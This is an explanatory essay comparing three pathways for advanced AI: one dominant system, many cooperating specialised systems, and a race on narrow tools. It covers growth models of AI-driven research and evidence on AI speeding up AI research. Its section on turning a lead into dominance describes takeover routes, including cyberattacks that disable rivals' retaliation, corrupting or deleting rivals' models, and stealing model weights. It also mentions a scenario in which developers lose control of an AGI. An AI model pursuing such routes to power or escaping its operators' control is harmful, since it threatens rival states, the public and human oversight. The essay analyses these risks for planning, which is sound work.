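# Three pathways for advanced AI: one dominant system, many specialised systems, or a race on narrow tools

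## What are the three pathways, and how do they differ?

Advanced AI is a loose term for AI systems far more capable than today's. Governments, companies and research institutes have to plan for such systems before they exist, often by reasoning through a few simplified courses of development, called stylised pathways. These pathways deliberately leave out most of the detail so that planners can compare consequences, and they are not forecasts.

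On the single-system pathway, one general AI system, or one project's family of systems, becomes far more capable than all others. On the component pathway, many specialised AI systems work together and reach a general capability that none of them has alone. On the narrow-tool pathway, rivals race to build AI that is very strong in particular domains, such as cyber operations or weapons, and nobody builds a general agent.

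### One drug, developed three ways

Imagine a company that wants a drug for a lung disease with no treatment.

On the single-system pathway, the company's staff give the goal to one AI system. The system reads the research, chooses a protein to target, designs candidate molecules and orders them from a contract laboratory. It studies the results, rejects most of the candidates, tries again, plans the clinical trial and drafts the application to the regulator. People still do the lab work, and patients still have to take the drug for the full length of the trial. But the system does nearly all the thinking, and very little of that thinking is specific to drugs, so the owner could set the same system to designing chips or planning a military campaign the following week.

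On the component pathway, the goal goes to an orchestrator, a system that splits a task, assigns the parts to other systems and combines the results. One system searches the literature, another predicts the shapes of proteins, another proposes molecules, and another does the trial statistics. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe an orchestrating agent that produces a financial analysis. It has one agent find company filings, a second pull out the figures and a third run code to look for trends, and then it writes the summary itself. None of the agents could have produced the analysis alone. People can be components too, such as a chemist who does one narrow job at the request of the collection of systems, provided the collection still sets the objectives.

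In a narrow-tool race, the company has a superb program for designing molecules but no AI that could run a project, so scientists choose the disease, judge the candidates and run the trial. The closest existing program is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, which *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists as an example of narrow AI. It becomes a race because other companies and governments have such programs too, and because knowing how molecules act on the body is useful for making poisons as well as medicines. A government that hears of a rival's program will want a better one, even if it has no interest in treating lung disease.

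The patient could not tell the three drugs apart. The pathways differ in who made the decisions along the way and in what else the AI's owner can now do.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people do, but definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Aguirre's definition of "full" AGI is much stricter. It requires a system that works autonomously and performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single human can do.

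So a system could meet the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues use but fail Aguirre's, either because it isn't good enough or because it is good enough but acts only when instructed. The second reason is important when comparing pathways, because a definition of AGI that requires autonomy leaves no term for a fully general system that acts only on request. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework avoids this problem by grading performance, breadth and autonomy on three separate scales. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) singles out this feature in its comparison of AGI definitions.

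The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effect and leaves its design open. Karnofsky's 2016 post *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* used the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He meant it to be more inclusive than AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability across the board). All three pathways could lead to transformative AI, and the component pathway could do so without any single system that qualified as AGI.

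An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps it chooses itself. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) focuses on agents that also act across several domains with limited external control. Tool AI informs or assists a person who makes the decisions. Aguirre treats passive tools and autonomous agents as the two ends of a spectrum, which seems right, since a coding assistant that edits files and then asks for approval is somewhere in the middle.

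Writers disagree about whether a tool must also be narrow. Dafoe (2022), in the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, gives the abacus and the dictionary as examples of tools and describes them as both narrow and unable to act without a user. Aguirre's Tool AI may contain general-purpose AI, so long as people can reliably control it. The distinction matters in practice because a narrow system can also be highly autonomous. Hendrycks and colleagues define "cyberwarfare AI" as AI that can design and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against targets such as energy grids. Such a system might be useless at everything else but still not need a person to approve each step, so a race on narrow tools can produce systems that are not Tool AI.

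A world is unipolar when one actor or system holds dominant power, and multipolar when several do. The extreme unipolar case is called a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able among other things to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

### Four variables

Each pathway combines answers to several questions, and people can easily slip from arguing about one question to arguing about another. Someone who objects that AI will be too specialised to take over the world may be making a claim about how general AI systems will be, who will own them, or both. It helps to separate four variables.

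Generality is the range of tasks that a system can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to dividing AI into only "narrow" and "general", and propose a five-level scale instead. It runs from a single speciality (level 1) through a family of related tasks, several different domains and most human cognitive domains to all human cognitive domains (level 5). *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, presents this scale alongside the two-way division in "Levels of AGI". Generality is distinct from skill, and all three pathways assume great skill at something. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go superbly but is only at level 1 for generality.

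Autonomy is how far a system acts without direction or oversight. The same authors grade it from 0, where the system does only what a person dictates, to 5, where it performs every task unsupervised. Their examples show that autonomy does not always rise with generality. They put a Waymo self-driving car at level 4 for autonomy but level 2 for generality, because it drives by itself but can do nothing else. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools such as browser control, gets 3 for both. These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but the Waymo example hardly depends on the exact numbers.

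The next variable is whether the capability sits in one system or in many. Counting systems doesn't quite settle this because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, cooperating agents may all be copies of one base model. For comparing pathways, the useful test is whether any one agent could do the whole range of tasks by itself. If one could, the copies are a family of general systems, and they belong on the single-system pathway if they are also far ahead of everything else. If none could, they are components. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar sign of general capability in a network, which is that its agents routinely solve tasks that no individual agent can solve alone, across a wide enough range of domains.

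The last difference is how many actors control the capability. One company could own every specialised system in the component pathway, along with the orchestrator, even though that pathway suggests a crowded market with many owners. The economics of AI may even encourage such concentration. Dafoe notes that training a new model often costs orders of magnitude more than running a copy of it, and high fixed costs with low running costs tend to favour a few large firms. Alternatively, several states could each own an AGI of roughly equal strength, so that there are fully general, highly autonomous systems but no dominant one. A group of countries could also jointly build and govern a single system.

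Even if each of the four variables has only two settings, there are sixteen combinations, and the three pathways cover only three of them. Several of the others are also possible. The most awkward omission is a world in which rival states each have an AGI. It doesn't fit the single-system pathway, because no system is far ahead, and it clearly doesn't fit the other two. The pathways are still useful because they are easier to keep in mind than sixteen combinations. But a conclusion that depends on one variable should be argued from that variable rather than from the pathway's name.

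### How older divisions compare

Writers have categorised possible AI futures before, mostly in ways that differ from these three pathways. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) distinguished three perspectives. The superintelligence perspective centres on an AI agent vastly more capable than humans, and Dafoe thought it most illuminating where progress is very fast. The ecology perspective focuses on a diverse, global population of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. The general-purpose-technology perspective compares AI with steam power, electricity and computers, which changed whole societies by changing many ordinary processes.

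The superintelligence perspective is close to the single-system pathway, but Dafoe allowed for "one or several" superintelligent agents, and several evenly matched ones would make a multipolar world. His ecology perspective includes Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services, a model in which general capability comes from a growing collection of task-focused services. This model is a precursor of the component pathway. The ecology perspective also includes Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which describes a world where copies of human minds running on computers have displaced biological humans from the economy. There are many of these copies, but each is as general as a person, so they are not components.

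The third match is the loosest, because a race on narrow tools is only one part of what the general-purpose-technology perspective covers. Dafoe had in mind changes such as a fall in labour's share of income, cheaper surveillance, more concentrated markets and less stable nuclear deterrence, and fairly mundane AI could cause most of these without a race. His 2022 chapter describes a general purpose technology broadly, as a valuable input to many processes that enables important complementary innovations. Such technologies often matter for military power, and Dafoe notes that their peaceful uses are often difficult to separate from their dangerous ones. A race on narrow tools could result from these conditions, as a special case.

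Dafoe also wrote that the perspectives are not mutually exclusive. Someone who worries mainly about superintelligence may still need the general-purpose-technology perspective to anticipate the political and economic conditions in which it would emerge. In the 2022 chapter he replaced the perspectives with three "lenses": AI as a general purpose technology, as an information technology and as an intelligence technology. Each lens is roughly a special case of the one before it. The lenses describe one technology from several sides, whereas the three pathways are competing courses of events, though one may still lead into another.

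*Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018), by the AI company GoodAI, follows an imaginary firm through three scenarios, meant as vivid examples and not as a complete list. In the first, the firm fears that its rivals are about to catch up, deploys its AGI before testing it adequately and loses control of it. In the second, developers take safety seriously. They may collaborate, perhaps through a global body that GoodAI called "United AI", or they may work in secret. Secret work leads either to one firm holding a monopoly on AGI or to several AGIs with different owners appearing at about the same time. In the third, narrow AI spreads through the economy and gradually turns into AGI, and power shifts in a slower and more controlled way.

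All of these scenarios end in AGI. They differ in how careful the developers are, how much they cooperate and how abrupt the change is. The lost-control and monopoly scenarios both resemble the single-system pathway. The three pathways leave out the branch with several AGIs. The gradual scenario starts from narrow AI, as a tool race does, but its narrow systems are a stage on the way to AGI, and rivalry does not define the scenario. Nothing in the roadmap corresponds to the component pathway, where general capability arises without any single system having it.

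Futures can also be divided by how they turn out for people. In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak describe two worlds, "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia", that rest on similar technical assumptions but differ in whether the change is for the better. They add that people might disagree about which name fits a given future. That is a good reason to define the pathways without reference to outcomes, since each of the three could go well or badly. Aaronson and Barak also describe "AI-Fizzle", a world in which AI progress stalls fairly soon. None of the three pathways covers this world, because they all assume that AI keeps getting much stronger.

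The table gives the usual setting of each variable on each pathway, along with the main departures that the pathway's definition still allows.

| Pathway | Generality | Autonomy | One system or many | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-system pathway | High | Usually high; low if the system acts only on request | One system, or one project's family | Usually one actor; possibly a consortium |
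| Component pathway | High for the collection, limited for each member | Varies by member; can be high for the collection | Many, working together | Usually many owners; possibly one company |
| Narrow-tool race | Low | Low for advisory tools; high for some cyber systems and weapons | Many, built separately | Two or more rivals, by definition |

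## How could one system pull ahead of all others?

On the single-system pathway, one project gets so far ahead of several capable competitors that they stop mattering. The usual explanation is that AI systems take over the work of AI research, which speeds up progress and turns a small lead into a large one. The large lead then becomes a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

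The best-known version of the argument is in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which treats the rate of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Bostrom argued that the faster a system improves, the less likely two projects are to go through this rise at the same time, and the more likely a singleton is to result.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into three camps and calls the one that expects a single system to pull ahead the "dominance doctrine". Its proponents expect that once AI does most or all of the research, the abilities of human experts will no longer limit the pace. If chips or energy become the limit, they think AI may ease that limit too, by speeding up the design and production of better chips. In their view, any gap between the leader and the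 rest can only grow from then on, so whoever reaches that point first, even narrowly, can't be caught.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the argument into a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and trains a model that is good at many things but best at helping with AI research. By early 2026 in the story, AI assistants have made the company's algorithmic progress (getting more capability out of the same computing power) 50% faster than it would be without them. OpenBrain is also progressing faster than its competitors, which widens its lead.

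### What a three-month lead is worth

Whether a gap "can only grow" depends on how capability feeds back into the speed of progress. A very small model is enough to see this. Let C stand for a project's capability, and suppose that it grows according to

dC/dt = kC^(1+φ)

The constant k sets the basic growth rate, and the exponent φ (phi) sets how that rate changes as capability rises. If φ is 0, capability grows by the same percentage every year, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If φ is above 0, the percentage rises as the AI gets better, and if φ is below 0, it falls.

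In this example, two otherwise identical projects start three months apart, each with a capability of 1 and a k of 0.5 per year. When φ = 1, the solution is C = 1/(1 − 0.5t), where t is the number of years since the project started. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is then 1 + 0.125/(1 − 0.5t), with t measured from the leader's start. The table gives this ratio for φ = 1 and for two less favourable values.

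| Years since the leader started | φ = −1 | φ = 0 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 1.75 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 3.5 |

With φ = 0 the ratio stays constant, and with φ below 0 it shrinks towards 1. With φ = 1 the ratio grows without limit, and the leader's capability becomes infinite after two years. No real system can have infinite capability, so the model must break down before then, and the last figure in the table indicates only the direction of change.

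In every column the follower reaches each level of capability exactly three months after the leader, but the amount a project gains in three months changes. A short lead can therefore be valuable even with φ = 0, provided the whole field moves fast. If k were 5 per year, capability would double about every seven weeks, and with a three-month lead the leader's capability would stay at about 3.5 times the follower's.

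C is an abstract index with no natural unit, so a claim about φ means little unless its author says what C measures. If C grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so someone who measured capability by the logarithm would find φ = −1 where someone who used C itself would find φ = 0.

The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues present it, predicts "exponentially compounding progress" and a gap that widens ever faster. Under exponential growth, the absolute gap widens but the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. So the doctrine also requires φ to be above 0, the doubling time to be short compared with the lead, or the leader to have a higher k than everyone else. Arguments about the single-system pathway are mostly about one of these conditions, and φ is the most disputed.

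### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The first link is partly in place. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The paper uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened and is not inevitable.

Outsiders have had one close look at Anthropic's progress, when staff of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate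 of March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Compute is the computing power used to build or run AI.

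These figures are less certain than they look. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

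Even so, the result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from METR's report that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

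*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a more controlled benchmark of one part of research. It measures how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results, separately from how well they write code. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the outcomes, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included curating training data and fine-tuning an existing model, and each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

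The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the baseline expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, though the 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because there were only eight tasks. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

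In the same experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores, ignoring how quickly each model got there. By that measure, models have improved at a steady pace since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months, with no significant sign of acceleration. The newest models reach a good answer much sooner than their predecessors did, which sounds like the start of an explosion, but the quality of their final answers has not shown a similar jump.

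They also didn't invent much. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality, and none had a structural component that was missing from the existing literature. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found none either. But the human experts didn't invent anything under these conditions either, so forty hours on one chip may not be enough for anyone to come up with a new idea. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a component.

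The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. And TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose which problem to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer in *TASTE*, where they asked models to judge 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. This suggests that models are weaker at picking questions than at pursuing them, although agreeing with experts isn't the same as being right.

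### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

A doubling of the pace doesn't by itself show that φ is above 0, because it could equally be a one-off rise in k, after which progress continues at the new rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one such jump to April 2024, when the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast as before. That roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Cotra notes that if the latest acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

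Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would accelerate by itself. They measure algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level, which avoids some of the trouble with an abstract C. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, with human labour and compute held fixed. If it raises the flow by less, growth fizzles out. An elasticity of exactly 1 corresponds to φ = 0 in the simple model.

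That elasticity is the sum of two effects. The first is that past discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. The second effect is specific to AI: better algorithms make more capable models, which then help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for the second effect to be decisive, each extra point on the Epoch index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, is about 9% since coding agents appeared. That would put φ below 0 for now, although they think the figure has been rising.

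Other evidence also supports the case for low returns. AI models improve slowly as compute grows, and each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the compute again. Algorithms have also improved at a steady rate while funding and the number of researchers grew rapidly, as one would expect if ideas were getting harder to find.

But diminishing returns matter less if research effort grows fast enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its case on this. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year because it depends on people. The compute in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year. Improvements after the main training added perhaps another factor of three. On the paper's estimate, total AI cognitive labour was growing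 more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. Once there is as much AI cognitive labour as human, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

Part of that growth comes from building more data centres, however, so it isn't strictly self-improvement, and it would slow down if chips, power or capital ran short. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks in the loop: human labour for the parts of research that AI can't do, compute for experiments, compute for running the AI researchers, data, and compute for training. How much a shortage of one input slows progress depends on how far the others can replace it. If every idea needs a large experiment to test it, even a million very capable AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

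Thomas Kwa applies the same reasoning to programming. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding can't more than double their output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and a strict bottleneck is an extreme case, since people find ways to do more of whatever has become easier. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

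TasteVal is relevant here because a researcher who designs better experiments needs less compute to learn the same amount. Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to the model of Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directed all experiments and no money went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself over most of the plausible range for one parameter, how strongly research output responds to the quality of the researchers. If a third of research spending still went to humans, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range. Once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget, progress wouldn't sustain itself anywhere in the range.

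Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. This raised from 51% to 88% the probability that better research judgement alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations. The results assume that a trend less than a year old continues and carries over from a single chip to the enormous clusters that leading companies use.

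φ is probably not above 0 yet, based on the one calibration that estimates it, but that calibration is rough, and the input that would change the answer is the one changing fastest. The present value of φ is also a poor guide to its future value, because full automation is possible and Jaffe and Sherburn's result depends heavily on whether humans are still part of the process.

### How large are the leads, and do they last?

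*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's domestic competitors three to nine months behind it and the leading Chinese project about six months behind. These figures are fictional, but a real comparison in the scenario's notes shows why leads are hard to measure. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1, which was competitive with OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and had something comparable to R1 before o1's release. If the leader doesn't release its best models, its real lead can grow even as the gap between public models shrinks.

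The advantage a given lead provides depends on how it is measured. On TasteVal's recent trend, a project three months behind the leader uses compute for experiments half as efficiently. On the trend in final scores, it is only about 15% worse off. The first figure fits the dominance doctrine quite well, while the second fits a close race in which no project pulls far ahead.

A follower can also make up some time by spending more. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient with compute. That is about the gain that 1.4 months of progress would have brought, and it cost 53% more money. The uncertainty range includes no gain, but if the effect is real, a well-funded rival could close a gap of a few weeks this way.

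A rival can catch up faster by stealing the leader's model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's security can keep out only low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups, and its executives realise that if China stole the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), Chinese research could speed up by nearly 50%. A thief gets the leader's current capability along with its research assistant, so in the simple model the ratio drops to 1 at once. Selling a model has a similar but weaker effect, because competitors can use it to speed up their own research unless the terms of sale prevent this. The leader could refuse to sell, but it would lose revenue that pays for chips.

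However, stealing a file does not give a project more computing power. In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, and the shortage holds it back even though its researchers do impressive work. The compute bottleneck makes a runaway acceleration less likely, because every project has to wait for chips, but it also protects whichever project has the most chips.

A lasting advantage of this kind could produce a large lead without any explosion. Suppose φ is 0 and two projects start level, but one's capability grows at 75% per year and the other's at 50%, both compounded continuously. The ratio between them doubles about every two years and nine months, and reaches ten to one after about nine years. Gradual progress can therefore still produce a dominant system, but not suddenly, so rivals have years in which to copy, steal, invest or combine against the leader.

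### From a lead to dominance

Being two or even ten times as capable as its rivals does not by itself give the leader power over them. The last step in the argument is a way to turn capability into power, and under the dominance doctrine this would mainly be weapons. Amadori and colleagues list candidates that proponents mention, including new weapons of mass destruction, defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, coordinated swarms of drones, and automated industry that can mass-produce all of this. With enough of them, the leader could neutralise its opponents' defences with few resources and little risk to itself. It could then force every other AI programme to stop, by threat or by attack, which would make its lead permanent.

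Some proponents hope for a gentler version, in which a coalition of democracies stays ahead and uses its lead to press other countries to join a non-proliferation agreement. Both versions assume the leader's operators keep control of their system.

Timing is a serious difficulty for this link. If the follower is three months behind, it will reach any given capability three months after the leader does. The leader therefore has three months to invent, build, deploy and use the decisive weapon, unless it has slowed the follower down or widened the gap in time as well as in capability. A faster intelligence explosion produces better designs within that period but does little to shorten the time it takes to build a factory.

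*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects the acceleration to be uneven for this reason. Fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would speed up most, while those that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up least. On that view, the quickest route to an advantage is through software. A leader might break into its rivals' computers and delete or quietly corrupt the models they are training, which would require no new hardware. Missile defences good enough to cancel a nuclear deterrent would require new hardware, and a state that still has its deterrent is hard to dominate, even if its AI is far behind.

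In *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan argues more broadly that AI will change society slowly. Before an invention has its full effect, someone has to turn the new method into a useful product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. A high score on a test of the model doesn't show that the product is useful. *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement with *AI 2027* to where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges inside a laboratory in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that research and real-world use have to keep informing each other and that the effects will unfold over decades.

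If AI systems need feedback from the world to improve, the single-system pathway faces a serious problem even before weapons are considered, because a project would have to release its systems where competitors can study them. The drop in TasteVal scores without a clear scoring method is weak evidence that they do need it. So is the distinction Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI code, and the broad capabilities that most valuable work requires, since AI could improve rapidly at the first without improving much faster at the second.

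The argument from diffusion is less convincing against a leader that doesn't need society to adopt anything. A government that wants to disable another country's command systems needs only one agency to use the tool well, and doesn't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganise. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that effects may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. The slow years could be the early part of the curve. In the table above, the leader's ratio with φ = 1 takes nine months to go from 1.14 to 1.25, and then reaches 3.5 within another eleven months.

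I think Narayanan and Kapoor make a better point when they doubt that AI's social effects can be predicted from the technology alone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observes that many people predicted AI would soon manipulate elections, which has not happened, while the spread of AI companions surprised most observers. Predictions that a given level of AI will deliver a given military advantage are at least as speculative, and no test of a model's abilities can settle them.

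A leader may be stronger than any one of its rivals but weaker than all of them together. Rivals who see its lead compounding have a strong reason to pool their chips and research before it is too late. In *AI 2027*, China does something like this internally, merging its best researchers into one collective that shares ideas, data and compute. Pooling between countries would be harder, but states have often formed alliances against whichever one was growing too strong. If growth is slow enough for such alliances to form, several powerful projects holding each other in check looks more likely than one that rules the rest.

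However, rivals need warning to form an alliance, and the acceleration that matters most happens inside companies. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It is sensible for a company to protect this information, but rivals would need it to know how far behind they are.

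## How could many specialised systems add up to general capability?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) accepts that AI may come to automate AI research and that progress may then become very fast. He expects this to happen through a growing collection of separate programs, each doing a limited job, and calls the end result comprehensive AI services. The case for a runaway leader usually places AI research inside one system, or one project's family of systems, which Drexler argues isn't necessary.

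### From single services to comprehensive ones

In this model, a service is a task that an AI system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Shah's (2019) summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service more narrowly as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a superb translation system would need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but each job ends with the translated text and doesn't require the system to make long-term plans.

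Drexler argues that specialised services could add up to general capability because developing a new service is also a service. There will always be a task that no existing service covers, but AI services could develop a new one for it. One would work out what the client wants, and others would propose a design, then train the new service, test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it. AI research consists of tasks such as improving training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires someone who is good at everything. If AI can gradually take over human tasks in general, it can take over these too.

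Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres, and no service in the collection can do this. The collection's development services adapt an existing scheduler or train a new one. The first schedule is slow and expensive to produce, but later ones are cheap. No single service can do everything even then, but the collection as a whole can take on any task for which it can build a service. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, uses "comprehensive" for this breadth, in place of the "general" in AGI.

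The collection also has to find the right service for each task. Neural networks often represent images, sentences or products as long lists of numbers, with similar items getting similar lists. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services in the same way and sending each task to the service whose list is closest. To show that this search is feasible, he cites an algorithm, used by Alibaba to recommend products, that finds the 100 nearest items among more than ten million in a few milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a slower service that trains a new model. If that fails too, it goes to a research service that looks for a new kind of model.

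Improvement comes from the whole research process. A better training method produces better research tools, which help to find the next method. No program needs to change its own code, because the development services can replace it with a newer version. Drexler thinks an agent that rewrote itself would be harder to build and no more useful, because it would need all the same research abilities in one autonomous system. In the simple growth model, φ could be above 0 for a whole industry as well as for a single system, so comprehensive AI services are compatible with an intelligence explosion.

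People's role would change from building systems to describing tasks and judging the results. Drexler thinks basic research could run with little human guidance, because a better algorithm has no effect on the world until someone applies it. Developing an application would need more guidance, because someone has to say what it is for.

### Drexler's forecast and his advice

The slides call the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the two parts need separate assessment. The descriptive part is that AI already develops as a set of services, that this can continue up to superhuman ability, and that high-level services will arrive before any self-improving general agent. The prescriptive part is that developers should deliberately keep to this pattern by giving systems bounded tasks, keeping development separate from use, testing components individually and having competing services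 check each other's work.

Drexler doesn't expect everyone to follow the advice. He thinks someone will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, because many people want to and good AI services would make it easier. But he thinks the advice fits the forecast well, since developers readily adopt rules that match what they would do anyway. That holds only if services perform about as well as a single agent would. If they perform much worse, the forecast fails and following the advice means giving up performance, which developers under commercial pressure may refuse to do.

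The forecast has a mixed record. AI has taken over research piece by piece, with people still involved, much as Drexler described. But he expected different jobs to need different networks, and doubted that training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks would bring an advantage. Large language models turned out to have that advantage. One model can now translate, write code, answer medical questions and hold a conversation. When developers want a specialist, they usually adapt a general model with further training or instructions.

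### A patchwork that nobody planned

The patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general capability will first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. It draws on Drexler's model, but Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a network that becomes general without anyone planning it, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

The argument starts from the unevenness of AI skills. A model may solve a doctoral-level problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one, so different agents can make up for each other's weaknesses. In the example of the financial report, the agents that find filings, extract figures and run code differ mainly in their tools and their scaffolding, the surrounding program that directs a model's steps. Scaffolding designed for company accounts tends to make an agent better at accounts and sometimes worse at other things, so developers can end up with specialists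 even if they start from similar models.

The agents also need to communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents built by different developers work together. With a shared standard, a group of 100 agents needs 100 adapters, one per agent, instead of 4,950 separate connections to link every pair. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

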